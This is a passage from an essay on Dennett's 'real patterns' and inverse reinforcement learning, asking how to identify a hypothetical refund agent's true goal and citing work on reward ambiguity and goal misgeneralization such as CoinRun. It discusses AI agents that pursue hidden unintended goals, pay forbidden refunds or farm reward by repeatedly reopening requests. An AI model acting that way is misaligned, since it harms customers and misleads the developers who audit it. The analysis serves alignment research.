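Suñé and Martínez's own definition uses Kolmogorov complexity. For a data set $D$, $K(D)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $D$, and $K(D\mid P)$ is the length of the shortest program that does so when it can use $P$ as an input. A pattern $Q$ carries information about $D$ if having it makes the program shorter. Such a pattern is dispensable for $D$ if there is another pattern $P$ such that

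$$K(D\mid P,Q)=K(D\mid P)\quad\text{and}\quad K(P)<K(Q).$$

In words, $P$ is simpler than $Q$, and anyone who has $P$ gains nothing from adding $Q$. A pattern is real if it carries information about at least one data set and is not dispensable for that data set. Suñé and Martínez add that the data must come from actual research. Otherwise, anyone could make a random string real by writing it out twice and calling the result a data set.

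Fair settlement is a simpler description of the first 900 requests than the cutoff goal, and once it is known, the clause about later requests adds no information about those 900 decisions. This test therefore excludes the clause from the description of the record even before request 901 arrives.

Compression would also drop a true clause, such as an exception for unchecked requests, if the record contained only checked ones. But a pattern needs only one suitable data set to be real, and a record of unchecked requests might be that data set. The exception could therefore be real even if one record can be described without it.

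The test also lets through exceptions that merely list past errors. Consider the goal "settle every request fairly except these nine", followed by the numbers of the nine failures. Adding it to fair settlement shortens the description of the record, so fair settlement does not make it dispensable. Under a two-part code, there is little reason to adopt it, because listing the failures takes about as many bits as it saves. The list also does not predict which request will go wrong next.

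Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, asks for more varied evidence. He notes that the Game of Life offers only one kind of data about its moving shapes, whereas scientists usually accept an object when independent kinds of evidence agree. Henri Poincaré, for example, refused to accept atoms until Jean Perrin's unrelated methods of counting them gave matching results. A counter in the refund agent's software that switched its behavior at 900 would be independent evidence for the cutoff goal. Without such evidence, the only support for the clause is a record that fits equally well without it.

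### The cost of interpretation

A defender of the cutoff goal could invent a word for it, defining "to fettle" a request as settling it fairly if it is among the first 900 and refusing it otherwise. "The agent fettles requests" is then as short as "the agent settles requests fairly", but the 20 bits have moved from the goal into the definition of "fettle", where a careless scorer might not count them.

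Tyler Millhouse's approach makes this trick harder. According to a Santa Fe Institute research brief, he argues in *Really Real Patterns* (2021) that a pattern is less likely to be real the more complex an interpretation it requires. An interpretation maps a system's physical states to the terms of the pattern, and the system instantiates the pattern well if a short program can compute that mapping. To find fettling rather than fair settlement in the agent's actions, the program must also count the requests and change its standard at 900.

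Millhouse's criterion therefore makes the cutoff goal somewhat less real than fair settlement but doesn't exclude it. The criterion works best against wilder attributions. Someone could claim that the agent is playing chess by using a large table to translate each refund into a move, but nearly all of the chess would be in the table. In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), Millhouse also argues that data scientists' practice undermines Dennett's traditional justification for real patterns, which treats a simple high-level model as a compressed record of a system's detailed behavior.

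### Usefulness and unity

In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, Wallace (2024) argues that whether a pattern is real depends on how well theories that include it explain and how reliably they predict. A sealed box of water contains about $10^{24}$ atoms, and describing them fully takes six numbers per atom. Fluid dynamics replaces these with a few smooth functions for density, pressure and temperature, and it predicts large-scale behavior that nobody could calculate atom by atom. Physicists can therefore say that the box contains a fluid. This standard gives no reason to call the cutoff goal real, because adding the clause explains none of the 900 decisions and makes later predictions worse.

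Wallace doubts, however, that calling a pattern "real" adds much. A scientist who uses a pattern and calls it real does the same science as one who uses it without the label. He puts more weight on how the higher-level description depends on the lower level. Physicists can derive the equations for fluids from the behavior of atoms. In the same way, he expects mechanisms in a person's brain to explain why beliefs and desires predict what the person does, and why those predictions can fail after brain damage. The refund agent's 900 decisions show that fair settlement has worked as a description of its behavior, but they don't explain why it has worked or what would make it fail.

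Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a condition specifically for beliefs and desires. Attributing them must unify behavior that would otherwise look unrelated. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. "It wants food" predicts these movements, but a simple reflex explains them all. Another animal might respond to many different signals with many different movements, and only getting food would connect the situations or the movements. Bennett would attribute a desire for food to this animal but not to the sea creature.

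The same condition helps to choose between possible goals. A monkey that gives an alarm call may want its companions to believe that a leopard is near, or it may only want them to climb a tree. If it also calls when they need to respond to a leopard in some other way, that supports the first attribution. All the calls would then convey that a leopard is near, but the goal of getting companions to climb would explain only some of them.

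Bennett's condition removes the cutoff clause from the refund agent's case, because none of the 900 requests falls under the clause and so it unifies nothing. Fair settlement could fail the condition too. If the agent simply pays whenever a message contains the word "damaged", that one rule covers the record, and attributing fairness adds no unity. The attribution has better support if the agent responds to many kinds of evidence by paying some customers, refusing others and asking a few for receipts, and only fairness connects these actions.

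Bennett also allowed for mistakes. An animal can be seeking food even when its movement brings none, provided the situation resembles ones in which that movement would have worked. By this standard, a forbidden refund is an understandable mistake in pursuing fairness if the request looked valid to the agent, given the information it had. If the nine forbidden refunds looked nothing like valid ones, the goal of fair settlement does not explain them, however well it compresses the rest of the behavior.

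### Whether any criterion guarantees a single winner

The cutoff goal is easy to reject in favor of fair settlement because it contains nothing useful that fair settlement lacks. A goal of ending conversations quickly is harder to reject. Suppose it mispredicts nine of the 900 decisions, as fair settlement does, but a different nine. The two goals then disagree about 18 requests and are both right about the other 882. Describing the agent's decisions takes about 73 bits for someone who knows only one of the goals, but roughly 18 for someone who knows both, one for each disagreement. Each goal therefore carries information that the other lacks, so both are real under Suñé and Martínez's definition, unless a simpler third pattern replaces one of them.

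Several patterns can be real at once, as they are in the height of the sea, and concerns for fairness and for speed may both influence the agent. If both do, neither is the agent's only goal, and the definition doesn't determine which will prevail when they conflict.

The other criteria may also fail to decide between two goals, because both can require equally simple interpretations and unify a wide range of actions. Bennett accepted that his condition often leaves the content of a belief or desire unsettled. He agreed with Dennett that if no evidence settles which of two beliefs an animal has, we should not suppose that one of them is the right one. Wallace accepts that descriptions can tie for best, and recommends using whichever suits the task. For the refund agent, the choice matters because the two goals give opposite predictions for those 18 requests, and someone who relies on either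 will be wrong about nine of them.

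## Two interpretations that fit equally well: Dennett's concession and its critics

The goals of fair settlement and quick endings explain the refund agent's record equally well. Near the end of *Real Patterns*, Dennett conceded that more evidence might never settle such a choice. He thought that two interpretations of one individual could predict equally well over the long run and still differ about something as serious as a suicide, with no further fact to make either correct.

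### Brown, Jones and Ella

Dennett imagined two people, Brown and Jones, who each attribute beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella and bet on what she will do. They agree on the broad outline of her mind, so they usually make the same bet. But each simplifies her mind differently, so their bets sometimes differ. For example, Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't.

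Dennett replied that if she does kill herself, it doesn't follow that Brown understood her better. Jones puts his failure down to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Over a long series, each of them may win some of the bets on which they disagree, though anyone who saw only this bet would think Brown had refuted Jones.

Dennett's concession covers only interpretations that stay compact and reliable. He did not think that an appeal to noise could save every interpretation. To maintain that Ella didn't believe the gun was loaded, someone might claim that she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, and then attribute that mistake to a fantasy that needs its own explanation. An interpretation that needs such additions has failed.

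On Dennett's view, there is no answer to whether Brown's or Jones's set of beliefs and desires was really Ella's, even if a closer look at her last moments might seem to favor Brown. The observer chooses between the two sets on practical grounds. Dennett accepted that there must be signs of Ella's decision taking effect in the seconds before she acts, and that an observer with enough detail might have found signs much earlier. But that observer would have given up the intentional stance for the design stance or the physical stance. Brown and Jones both ignore that level of detail because they want predictions they can make in practice. Besides, the signs show what Ella is about to do, and nobody claims that this is indeterminate.

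Dennett's claim is weaker than McAllister's view that all patterns are real if any are, because Dennett requires both interpretations of Ella to predict her behavior well.

### A thousand bets

Suppose Brown and Jones each make 1,000 bets on questions with two possible answers. Both are right in 900 cases and both are wrong in 40. Only Brown is right in 30, and only Jones in the remaining 30. Each therefore wins 930 bets, or 93%.

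Someone who knew both interpretations, and could foresee who would win each of the 60 disputed bets, would follow Brown in 30 and Jones in the other 30, and would win 960 bets overall. Her merged interpretation would beat both originals, and some of what Brown and Jones had called noise would turn out to be pattern. Dennett rules this out by supposing that there is no pattern in the victories that would let either man improve his theory. His argument depends on this condition, because without it Brown and Jones would just have two incomplete versions of a better interpretation.

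With the efficient code used earlier for Dennett's dots, we can calculate how many bits each kind of knowledge saves. The figures leave out the bits needed to state the interpretations and any rule for predicting which one wins.

| What the predictor knows | Bets won | Bits to describe the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| One interpretation | 930 | 366 |
| Both, but not who will win the disputed bets | about 930 | 299 |
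| Both, and who will win the disputed bets | 960 | 239 |

A rule that predicts every winner saves 60 bits, so it is worth adding only if it takes fewer than 60 bits to state. A list of the winners takes about 60 bits to state, so adding it gives no net saving.

Knowing both interpretations helps even when nobody can tell in advance which one will be right. When Brown and Jones agree, they are right in 900 cases out of 940, or about 96%. When they disagree, each is right half the time. Someone who knows both interpretations can bet heavily when they agree and not bet when they disagree, although she can't expect to win more bets than Brown or Jones.

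When there are only two possible answers, equally accurate interpreters always win half the bets on which they disagree, which is no better than tossing a coin. Once Brown learns that Jones disagrees about Ella's suicide, his 93% record no longer supports his prediction, and Jones's record doesn't support his more reassuring one. Dennett's view is easier to defend when there are more possible answers. If Ella chooses from ten dishes, an interpreter who is right half the time does far better than chance, so both patterns can have predictive value even where they conflict.

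Dennett can stipulate that the victories have no pattern, but an investigator can't observe the absence of one. An even split in 60 disputed bets is compatible with one interpreter winning anywhere from about 37% to 63% of such bets in the long run. Even if the long-run split is exactly even, there may be a rule that nobody has found. Tests for order in the errors can reveal such a rule, but no finite record can show that none exists. Suppose the refund agent acts for speed whenever many customers are waiting, and for fairness otherwise. Queue length then predicts which goal the agent will act on, and the two goals become parts of a single, better description. An investigator who never recorded queue length would see only a tie between the two interpretations.

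Dennett's earlier story, in which Brown and Jones bet on a series of dots, does not meet the condition. Brown can often tell when Jones's pattern will fail, and Jones could learn Brown's method if he wanted to make fewer errors. In Ella's case, neither man can learn from the other how to win the disputed bets.

### Translators and temperature scales

Dennett took the idea of indeterminacy from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine imagined a translator who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit" and tests her guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions. The speaker says yes when another rabbit appears and no when an owl does.

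A second translator guesses that the word means "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part". Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of one, so the speaker's answers support both translations equally. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which is right. *Quine's Indeterminacy* (George, 2014) states the general doctrine that there is no single correct way to understand another person's sentences.

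Quine infers that when the evidence can't decide between two translations, there is no fact about which one is right. This inference relies on two further views. He held that a question has no answer if the physical facts don't settle it, and that the only physical facts relevant to meaning are facts about how speakers are disposed to behave. Someone who thinks that a speaker's inner workings also help determine what she means can accept everything Quine says about the evidence and still reject his conclusion.

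Davidson, a former student of Quine's, accepted the principle, but his comparison with temperature scales suggests that he thought it almost trivial. In a passage that appears in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett* (Engel, 1995), he explains that we can assign our own sentences to another person's thoughts in many ways, and that the real facts are whatever stays the same across these assignments. Similarly, forecasts of 10°C and 50°F are either both right or both wrong, because a fixed formula converts one into the other.

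Dennett rejected the analogy because no formula converts Brown's prediction that Ella will kill herself into Jones's prediction that she won't. Their disagreement also goes further than the one in the rabbit example, where both translators expect the same answers from the speaker.

Davidson could still keep part of his analogy. The 940 predictions on which Brown and Jones agree stay the same whichever interpretation we use. He could say that these reflect the facts about Ella's mind, and that the 60 on which they disagree come from the interpreters' different ways of simplifying her. If so, the evidence supports neither man's view of whether she wants to die, and Jones's good record is not a reason to decide against getting her help.

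In a footnote, Dennett describes two people who agree exactly on what a device will do but take it for two different Turing machines, which are abstract computers that follow a fixed table of rules. Both think the device sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which of its actions are errors. Dennett held that there is no answer to the question of which machine it really is.

Suppose a faulty calculator adds correctly whenever the sum is below ten, always answers 12 to 7 + 5, and always answers 4 to 6 + 8. If it is meant to be an ordinary adding machine, its answer to 6 + 8 is an error. If it is meant to give only the last digit of the sum, its answer to 7 + 5 is the error. Two people who know all this can disagree about what the calculator is meant to do, and watching it will never settle the matter because they both predict the same answers. Similarly, two reviewers could predict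 every refund the agent will pay and still disagree about which refunds are mistakes.

### Can we find beliefs one at a time?

If an investigator could establish separately whether Ella wants to die, then either Brown or Jones would be wrong about her, however well he had done on other bets. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore rejected the idea that attributing beliefs depends on assuming the believer to be rational. They argued that attributing beliefs would have some predictive value even if people who believe $p$, and also believe that $p$ implies $q$, believed $q$ only 87% of the time. Dennett (1993) replies to their view in *Back from the Drawing Board*.

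Dennett objected that nobody could measure this percentage in the way they imagined. Suppose people fill in a 999-page true-or-false questionnaire and, in 13% of the relevant cases, mark $p$ as true, "if $p$ then $q$" as true, and $q$ as false. Their last answer would be excellent evidence that they hadn't understood the other two sentences, and so hadn't believed them. Each attribution depends on others, a problem Dennett called the Quinian circle. Finding the sentences written in people's brains wouldn't break the circle, because we would still need to show that they were stored beliefs and not just memorized sentences.

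Fodor and Lepore hoped that psychological laws linking one mental state to another would provide independent evidence. Dennett answered that the plausible candidates are really rules of interpretation. For example, everyone who believes that five is greater than three also believes that three is less than five, because we wouldn't credit anyone with the first belief if they lacked the second. A law that didn't depend on rationality would be very odd, such as a law that everyone who wants to go to Paris thinks candy is a better Valentine's present than flowers. Dennett had never seen a plausible law of this kind.

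His reply shows that no single answer or action can settle what Ella wants, but all the evidence together might still settle it. Someone solving a crossword also judges each word by the words that cross it, and usually ends up with only one solution.

### Patterns and their observers

According to Dennett, John Haugeland complained that *Real Patterns* shifts between the reality of a pattern and the reality of its elements, and between patterns as things someone can recognize and patterns as things that exist whether or not anyone is looking. If a pattern exists only because someone recognizes it, then the two equally real patterns that Brown and Jones see might be no more than their different habits of seeing.

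Dennett admitted that the first ambiguity was a slip, but he thought his definition of randomness had already removed the second. On his account, any series that is not mathematically random has a pattern that some possible observer could recognize, even if that observer would have to be the whole universe. Engel accepts that this makes Brown's and Jones's patterns objective, but says it can't help us choose between them, because both meet this standard.

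Haugeland also had a more demanding idea of recognition. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* explains that he took chess as his model. We can recognize pieces as rooks, queens and pawns because we know the standards that make a game chess. If a player moves a rook diagonally, the others object that the move breaks the rules rather than dismissing it as noise. In Ella's case, this suggests that an interpretation needs standards for which failures it may tolerate. Dennett already has one such standard, since he rejects the interpreter who talks about chocolates in foil. But he treats a wrong prediction about suicide the same as one about lobster, and a stricter standard might distinguish them.

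Engel himself objects that Dennett never explains how patterns in beliefs and desires relate to physical ones. Dennett had said that "pattern-transduction" might have been a better term than recognition. Engel points out that transduction, such as a telephone receiver turning a current into sound, works by a law. If something equally systematic connects Ella's physical states with her desires, those states seem to determine what she wants. If nothing does, it looks like a coincidence that attributing desires to her predicts her behavior.

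Dennett's remarks to Fodor and Lepore suggest a reply. Cars nearly always start only after someone uses a key, because designers have to weigh the risk of theft against the cost of locks. This regularity has a good explanation, even though it isn't a law of nature and allows exceptions. But the explanation comes from the design of cars, and an account of Ella's design might support Brown's interpretation or Jones's.

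### What the system was selected to do

The builder of the faulty calculator could say that she built it to add, which would make its answer to 6 + 8 an error. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan gives natural selection a similar role in determining what people and animals think and want.

Millikan begins with a puzzle about prediction. Suppose you can see one corner of a sheet of paper, and the ink marks on it look like the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. You would expect the rest of the sheet to show the rest of Stockholm only if you thought someone had drawn a map. Similarly, a few sensible actions give us reason to expect more only if something has designed the creature to act sensibly. Millikan concludes that the intentional stance rests on the design stance, and that what a creature's inner states represent depends on what evolution and learning selected them to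 do. What they were selected to do is a historical fact, and it can be determinate even if our evidence doesn't settle it.

She accepts that selection sometimes leaves content unclear. When a frog flicks its tongue at a passing fly, there may be no exact answer to whether its eye signals a fly or food. An organ might also evolve under pressure to carry two slightly different kinds of information. She argues that such problems are local and don't spread through the creature's other states as they would in Quine's picture.

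Millikan also denies that every predictable effect of behavior is a goal. In her example, William tries to impress people by belittling their accomplishments beside his own, which insults them. We can reliably predict the insults, but he doesn't intend them. Similarly, if fair decisions usually take little time, the refund agent's quick conversations might be a side effect of its fairness. Attributing a goal of speed to the agent would still predict nearly the same actions as attributing a goal of fairness.

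Dennett held that functions need interpretation too. Biologists who say what an organ is for always justify the claim by giving reasons that nobody had, since no one designed the organ. Millikan answers that natural selection has no beliefs, so there is no network of beliefs for an interpreter to rearrange. This is a good answer to the worry that indeterminacy spreads from one belief to another, but it does not rule out a history of selection that favors two goals equally.

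Training is the closest thing a language model has to selection, and developers can keep a record of it. If they rewarded fair decisions even when these took longer, Millikan's approach supports fairness as the goal. If every decision they rewarded was both fair and quick, the record supports both goals. Developers may also have intended fairness while their rewards favored speed. We would then have to decide whether the agent's function comes from what its developers intended or from what its training rewarded, and the choice changes which refunds count as errors.

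David Lewis proposed a different constraint, that a correct interpretation favors more natural properties. He thought some properties are more natural than others because they mark real similarities between things. This helps against strange interpretations, since being a rabbit seems more natural than being an undetached rabbit-part, and settling requests fairly seems more natural than settling only the first 900 fairly. It helps less with Ella's case, because wanting to die is not obviously less natural than wanting to live.

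### Why two good solutions are rare

Dennett later stressed how seldom such ties occur. In a passage from *Intuition Pumps*, quoted in *Intuition Pumps quotes by Daniel Dennett* (2013), he cites what he calls the cryptographer's maxim, that anyone who finds one solution to a puzzle has found the only one, except in special circumstances. He added that these exceptions show a single solution is not guaranteed, so he limited his concession but did not withdraw it.

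*On the nature of purpose* (Ammann, 2021) discusses the same idea as it appears in letters between Dennett and the philosopher Alex Rosenberg. Dennett asks Rosenberg to consider a crossword with two different solutions and no fact to settle which is correct. Composing even a small one would take great effort. It would be far harder to take everything people have ever said, in all languages, and produce two equally good versions of Google Translate that disagreed.

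The thousand bets show why luck hardly ever produces a second solution. An interpretation unrelated to Ella has about a 1 in $2^{638}$ chance of winning at least 930 of the bets. There are only $2^{100}$ 100-bit descriptions, so we shouldn't expect even one of them to do this well by accident.

But Jones agrees with Brown on 940 bets because both men understand a good deal about Ella, not by accident. The maxim counts against a completely different interpretation that works equally well, and much less against one that differs in a few places. A crossword also leaves no room for errors, whereas Brown and Jones each allow 70. Wherever two interpretations disagree, at least one is wrong, so the number of disagreements can't exceed their combined errors. Brown and Jones can therefore disagree on up to 140 bets, while two interpretations with no errors can't disagree at all. For the refund agent,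 nine errors under each goal allow at most 18 disagreements, which is the number described earlier.

A commenter on Ammann's essay pointed out that some political messages mean one thing to the general public and another to a smaller audience. The speaker chooses words that fit both meanings, as the composer of a two-solution crossword does. Training an AI system can produce a similar overlap without anyone planning it. If nearly all the behavior that developers reward is both fair and quick, an agent that pursues speed will usually act like one that pursues fairness. The two goals are then likely to lead to different behavior mainly in cases that were rare or absent in training, and we can infer little from the agent's good record about which goal it will follow in those cases.

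## Which other goals the same behavior allows

Someone had to think of ending conversations quickly before it could compete with fair settlement as an explanation of the refund agent's record. A more systematic method starts from the behavior and works out which goals would produce it. The theory for this comes from inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward function, which assigns a number to each step a system can take, and an algorithm looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning takes the policy as given and infers the reward function.

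Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal. This set includes goals nobody has thought of, provided the investigator's description of the situation covers what those goals concern. It also includes every constant reward. When every step gets the same reward, all policies get the same total and are therefore optimal, so any observed behavior is consistent with indifference to what happens. Ng and Russell excluded such rewards by choosing the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This assumes that the system had the strongest possible reason for everything it did, including its mistakes.

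### Rewards that recommend the same behavior

Suppose a refund request is either open or settled, and at each step the agent can leave it as it is or change it. Rewards lose 10% of their value with each step of delay, so the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The table shows the points the agent gets under three reward functions.

| Step | Reward for being settled | The same reward after shaping | Reward for settling |
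|---|---|---|---|
| An open request stays open | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent settles an open request | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| A settled request stays settled | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent reopens a settled request | 0 | −10 | 0 |

The shaped reward comes from the reward for being settled by a method called potential shaping. We give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and change the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$:

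$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

If an open request has a potential of 0 and a settled one has 10, settling a request earns 1 + 9 − 0 = 10 points, leaving it settled earns 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, and reopening it earns 0 + 0 − 10 = −10. Over a long sequence of steps, the added terms cancel except for the potential of the first state, which the agent can't change. With or without shaping, an agent collects 10 points in total if it settles an open request and then leaves it alone, and about 5.3 if it keeps settling and reopening it.

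Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Without further assumptions about the environment, the only other change to the reward that guarantees this is multiplying it by a positive number.

The original reward describes an agent that wants requests to be settled, and the shaped one describes an agent that enjoys settling them and hates reopening them. The same actions are best under both rewards, and a fixed formula converts one into the other, even though the motives sound different. Davidson's comparison with temperature scales fits this case well.

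The reward for settling is a real rival. Under it, settling and reopening the same request forever earns about 53 points, so an agent with this goal will do that if it can. If the shop's software doesn't allow reopening, the best behavior under all three rewards is to settle the request and leave it alone, so the record won't show which goal the agent has until someone adds a reopen button.

### Which differences show up later

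In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what remains ambiguous about a reward even with unlimited data. They treat this ambiguity as harmless for a particular use if every reward that fits the data gives the same result there. The table applies their classification to an agent that always takes the best action.

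| Where two rewards differ | Example | What would make the agent act differently |
|---|---|---|
| Overall scale | Counting in cents instead of dollars | Nothing |
| Potential shaping | Being settled, with or without shaping | Nothing |
| Steps that can't happen | Reopening, where the software forbids it | The step becomes possible |
| Outcomes of one action, with the same average | A satisfied customer or a complaint | The odds change |
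| How bad the rejected options are | Which option comes second | The best option disappears |

Even opposite goals can fit the same behavior if their rewards for it have the same average. Suppose that offering a partial refund satisfies half of all customers and makes the other half complain. One reward gives four points for a satisfied customer and none for a complaint, and another does the reverse. The offer is worth two points on average under both, so observing more offers cannot show whether an agent wants satisfied customers or complaints. If customers then become easier to please and 90% are satisfied, the offer is worth 3.6 points under the first reward and 0.4 under the second.

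Skalse and colleagues proved that the gap can be as large as we like. A reward of −18 for a satisfied customer and 22 for a complaint also averages two points at even odds, but at the new odds the offer is worth −14. An inferred reward may therefore give no guidance when the odds change. The proof requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action and the situation. They suggest collecting data from several environments, since most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar ambiguities.

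They also found that mistakes can narrow the set of rival goals. An agent that always takes the best action never reveals how it ranks the others. But if it makes serious errors less often than minor ones, in the way MacDermott and colleagues assumed for MEG, then the frequency of each error shows how much worse that action is by the agent's own standard. An interpreter who dismisses the errors as noise loses this information. The inference depends on how accurate the assumption about errors is, though, and Skalse and colleagues note that real behavior rarely matches it exactly.

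### Splitting behavior into a goal and a planner

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens when we don't know how well the agent pursues its goal. They were interested in human preferences, but their mathematics applies to any policy. They define a planner as anything that turns a reward into a policy, so a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ explain a policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. The usual explanation of the refund agent combines a reward for fairness with a planner that goes wrong in one case out of a hundred.

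Any reward can explain any policy $\pi$, given the right planner. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate planner-reward pairs that explain $\pi$ but give no useful information about its goal, and a fourth pair that reverses the intended goal.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Follows $\pi$ whatever the reward is | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever $\pi$ does, 0 for anything else |
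| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever $\pi$ does, 0 for anything else |
| Mistakes every reward for its negative, then plans as the intended planner does | The negative of the intended reward |

With the reversed pair, the refund agent wants to treat customers unfairly but plans so badly that it nearly always treats them fairly.

We might expect simplicity, measured as before by the length $K(x)$ of the shortest program for $x$, to rule these pairs out. Any pair that explains $\pi$ gives us a program for $\pi$, because we only have to apply the planner to the reward. So

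$$K(\pi)\le K(p,R)+c_1.$$

In the other direction, a short addition turns a program for $\pi$ into a planner $p_\pi$ that always follows $\pi$, paired with a reward of zero:

$$K(p_\pi,0)\le K(\pi)+c_2.$$

Together, these give $K(p_\pi,0)\le K(p,R)+c_1+c_2$ for every pair that explains $\pi$, including the intended one. The two constants are small in any reasonable programming language. The same argument covers the other two degenerate pairs, and the reversed pair needs only two extra minus signs.

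A two-part code has the same weakness. It penalizes the goal "do exactly this" for its length, but a degenerate pair can reuse the shortest available description of the behavior. For example, "settles requests fairly with 1% errors, whatever its reward is" predicts the same behavior as the goal of fairness and is about as long. Compression can therefore predict the agent's behavior well without identifying its goal.

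Armstrong and Mindermann suspect, but do not prove, that the intended planner-reward pair is longer than the degenerate ones because it has to specify which actions are mistakes. People's judgments about which actions are mistakes vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. They also show that counting computing time doesn't solve the problem, and neither does limiting the complexity of just the planner or just the reward.

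Under the argument's assumptions, the investigator already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so more observation doesn't help. The investigator can use a reopen button to expose the agent rewarded for settling, but not to distinguish a fair agent from an unfair one that always fails in the same way.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

Choosing among goals that fit the same behavior requires beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions. They argue that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about one another's motives.

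The simplest assumption is that the system always does what is best for its goal. Economists assume something similar when they infer people's preferences from their choices. Under this assumption every failure is intended, so the refund agent must have wanted to pay the nine forbidden refunds. We can allow for mistakes by assuming that the agent errs at random and makes serious errors less often. But then a mistake that recurs in the same circumstances looks like a preference. An investigator can also model particular weaknesses, such as shortsightedness, but this helps only with the weaknesses she has thought of.

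Measuring a model's abilities separately, as Everitt's group did, limits how much of its behavior we can attribute to its planner. This works if the model tries as hard in the ability tests as it does elsewhere, which is itself an assumption about its goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which knowing how a decision was made would help identify the goal behind it. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that loses only if he holds two particular cards. She matches his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that he has the better hand. The two rewards are opposites, but her choice fits both. Inspecting her decision procedure could show whether it relies on the cards or on Bob's manner, but only if the inspector correctly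 identifies what each part of the procedure represents.

### Agents that went right instead of getting the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earned 10 points and nothing else earned any. During training, which covered 100,000 levels and 200 million steps, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so getting the coin and going right required the same moves. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its developers rewarded.

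The goal "go to the wall" also fits the training levels. When the researchers tested this by making the wall permeable, the agent kept going right all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward to guide training, gave its highest estimates at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The agent's movements and the critic's estimates therefore suggested different unintended goals. "Go right" also doesn't fully explain the agent's behavior, because the agent missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see the coin would have.

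Goal-directedness scores don't detect this kind of failure. Langosco and colleagues applied the agents-and-devices method of Orseau and colleagues to paths through a grid. The method gave a 99.99% probability that an agent had produced the path, whether the path led to the goal's true position or to the position the goal had occupied in training. A path that mostly wandered at random got 6.7%.

Fairly small changes in training made a large difference. When the coin was in a random place in 2% of the training levels, agents pursued it far more reliably. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to go for coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, it continued to rely on location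 until they had made the region where the cheese could appear quite large.

The 2% result also shows why a long list of rival goals is weak evidence of misalignment. Countless strange rules would match "get the coin" on all the training levels, including those with randomly placed coins, and differ from it elsewhere. Yet the agents learned something close to the intended goal, so training must favor some goals over others. Langosco and colleagues expect it to favor goals that are simpler than the intended one or that pay off more often. In another of their games, agents earned points for opening chests and needed a key for each. An agent trained where keys were scarce kept collecting every key it could find when keys were plentiful, although it needed only half of them. For the refund agent, "end conversations quickly" is a more plausible rival than the cutoff goal because speed is easy to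 detect and every conversation offers a chance to pursue it.

A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent called ACE learned to pursue the coin even though the coin was on the right in every training level. ACE kept learning on the test levels but received no rewards there. Those levels can show that the coin and the right-hand end are separate, but without rewards they can't show which one the developers want, so that choice depends on an assumption in the algorithm.

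### Recovering a language model's training objective

Researchers have recently applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) credit Jared Joselowitz and colleagues with using it to uncover inconsistent preferences in these models, but object that earlier attempts usually return a single reward and hide the alternatives. Their own method estimates how plausible each of many rewards is.

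They began by training small and medium-sized models to avoid toxic language, with a toxicity classifier providing the reward, so they knew the true objective. For each prompt, they took one continuation from the trained model and one from the original model, and assumed that the trained model's continuation $o^+$ ranks above the original's, $o^-$. They described each text by a list of numerical features $\phi(o)$ and defined its reward as a weighted sum of those features, with weights $\theta$. The probability of the observed ranking is then

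$$P(o^+\succ o^-)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\,\theta\cdot(\phi(o^+)-\phi(o^-))}},$$

where $\alpha$ measures how reliably the ranking follows the reward. If we reverse the signs of both $\alpha$ and $\theta$, every probability stays the same. The prior over the weights doesn't change either, because it is symmetric around zero. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair, a model that likes toxic language and is bad at producing it. Only the assumption that $\alpha$ is positive excludes it.

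The inferred reward ranked 75% of the pairs correctly for a Llama model with one billion parameters and 77% for one with eight billion. On a second task, where the objective was helpfulness, it ranked about 73% correctly for both models.

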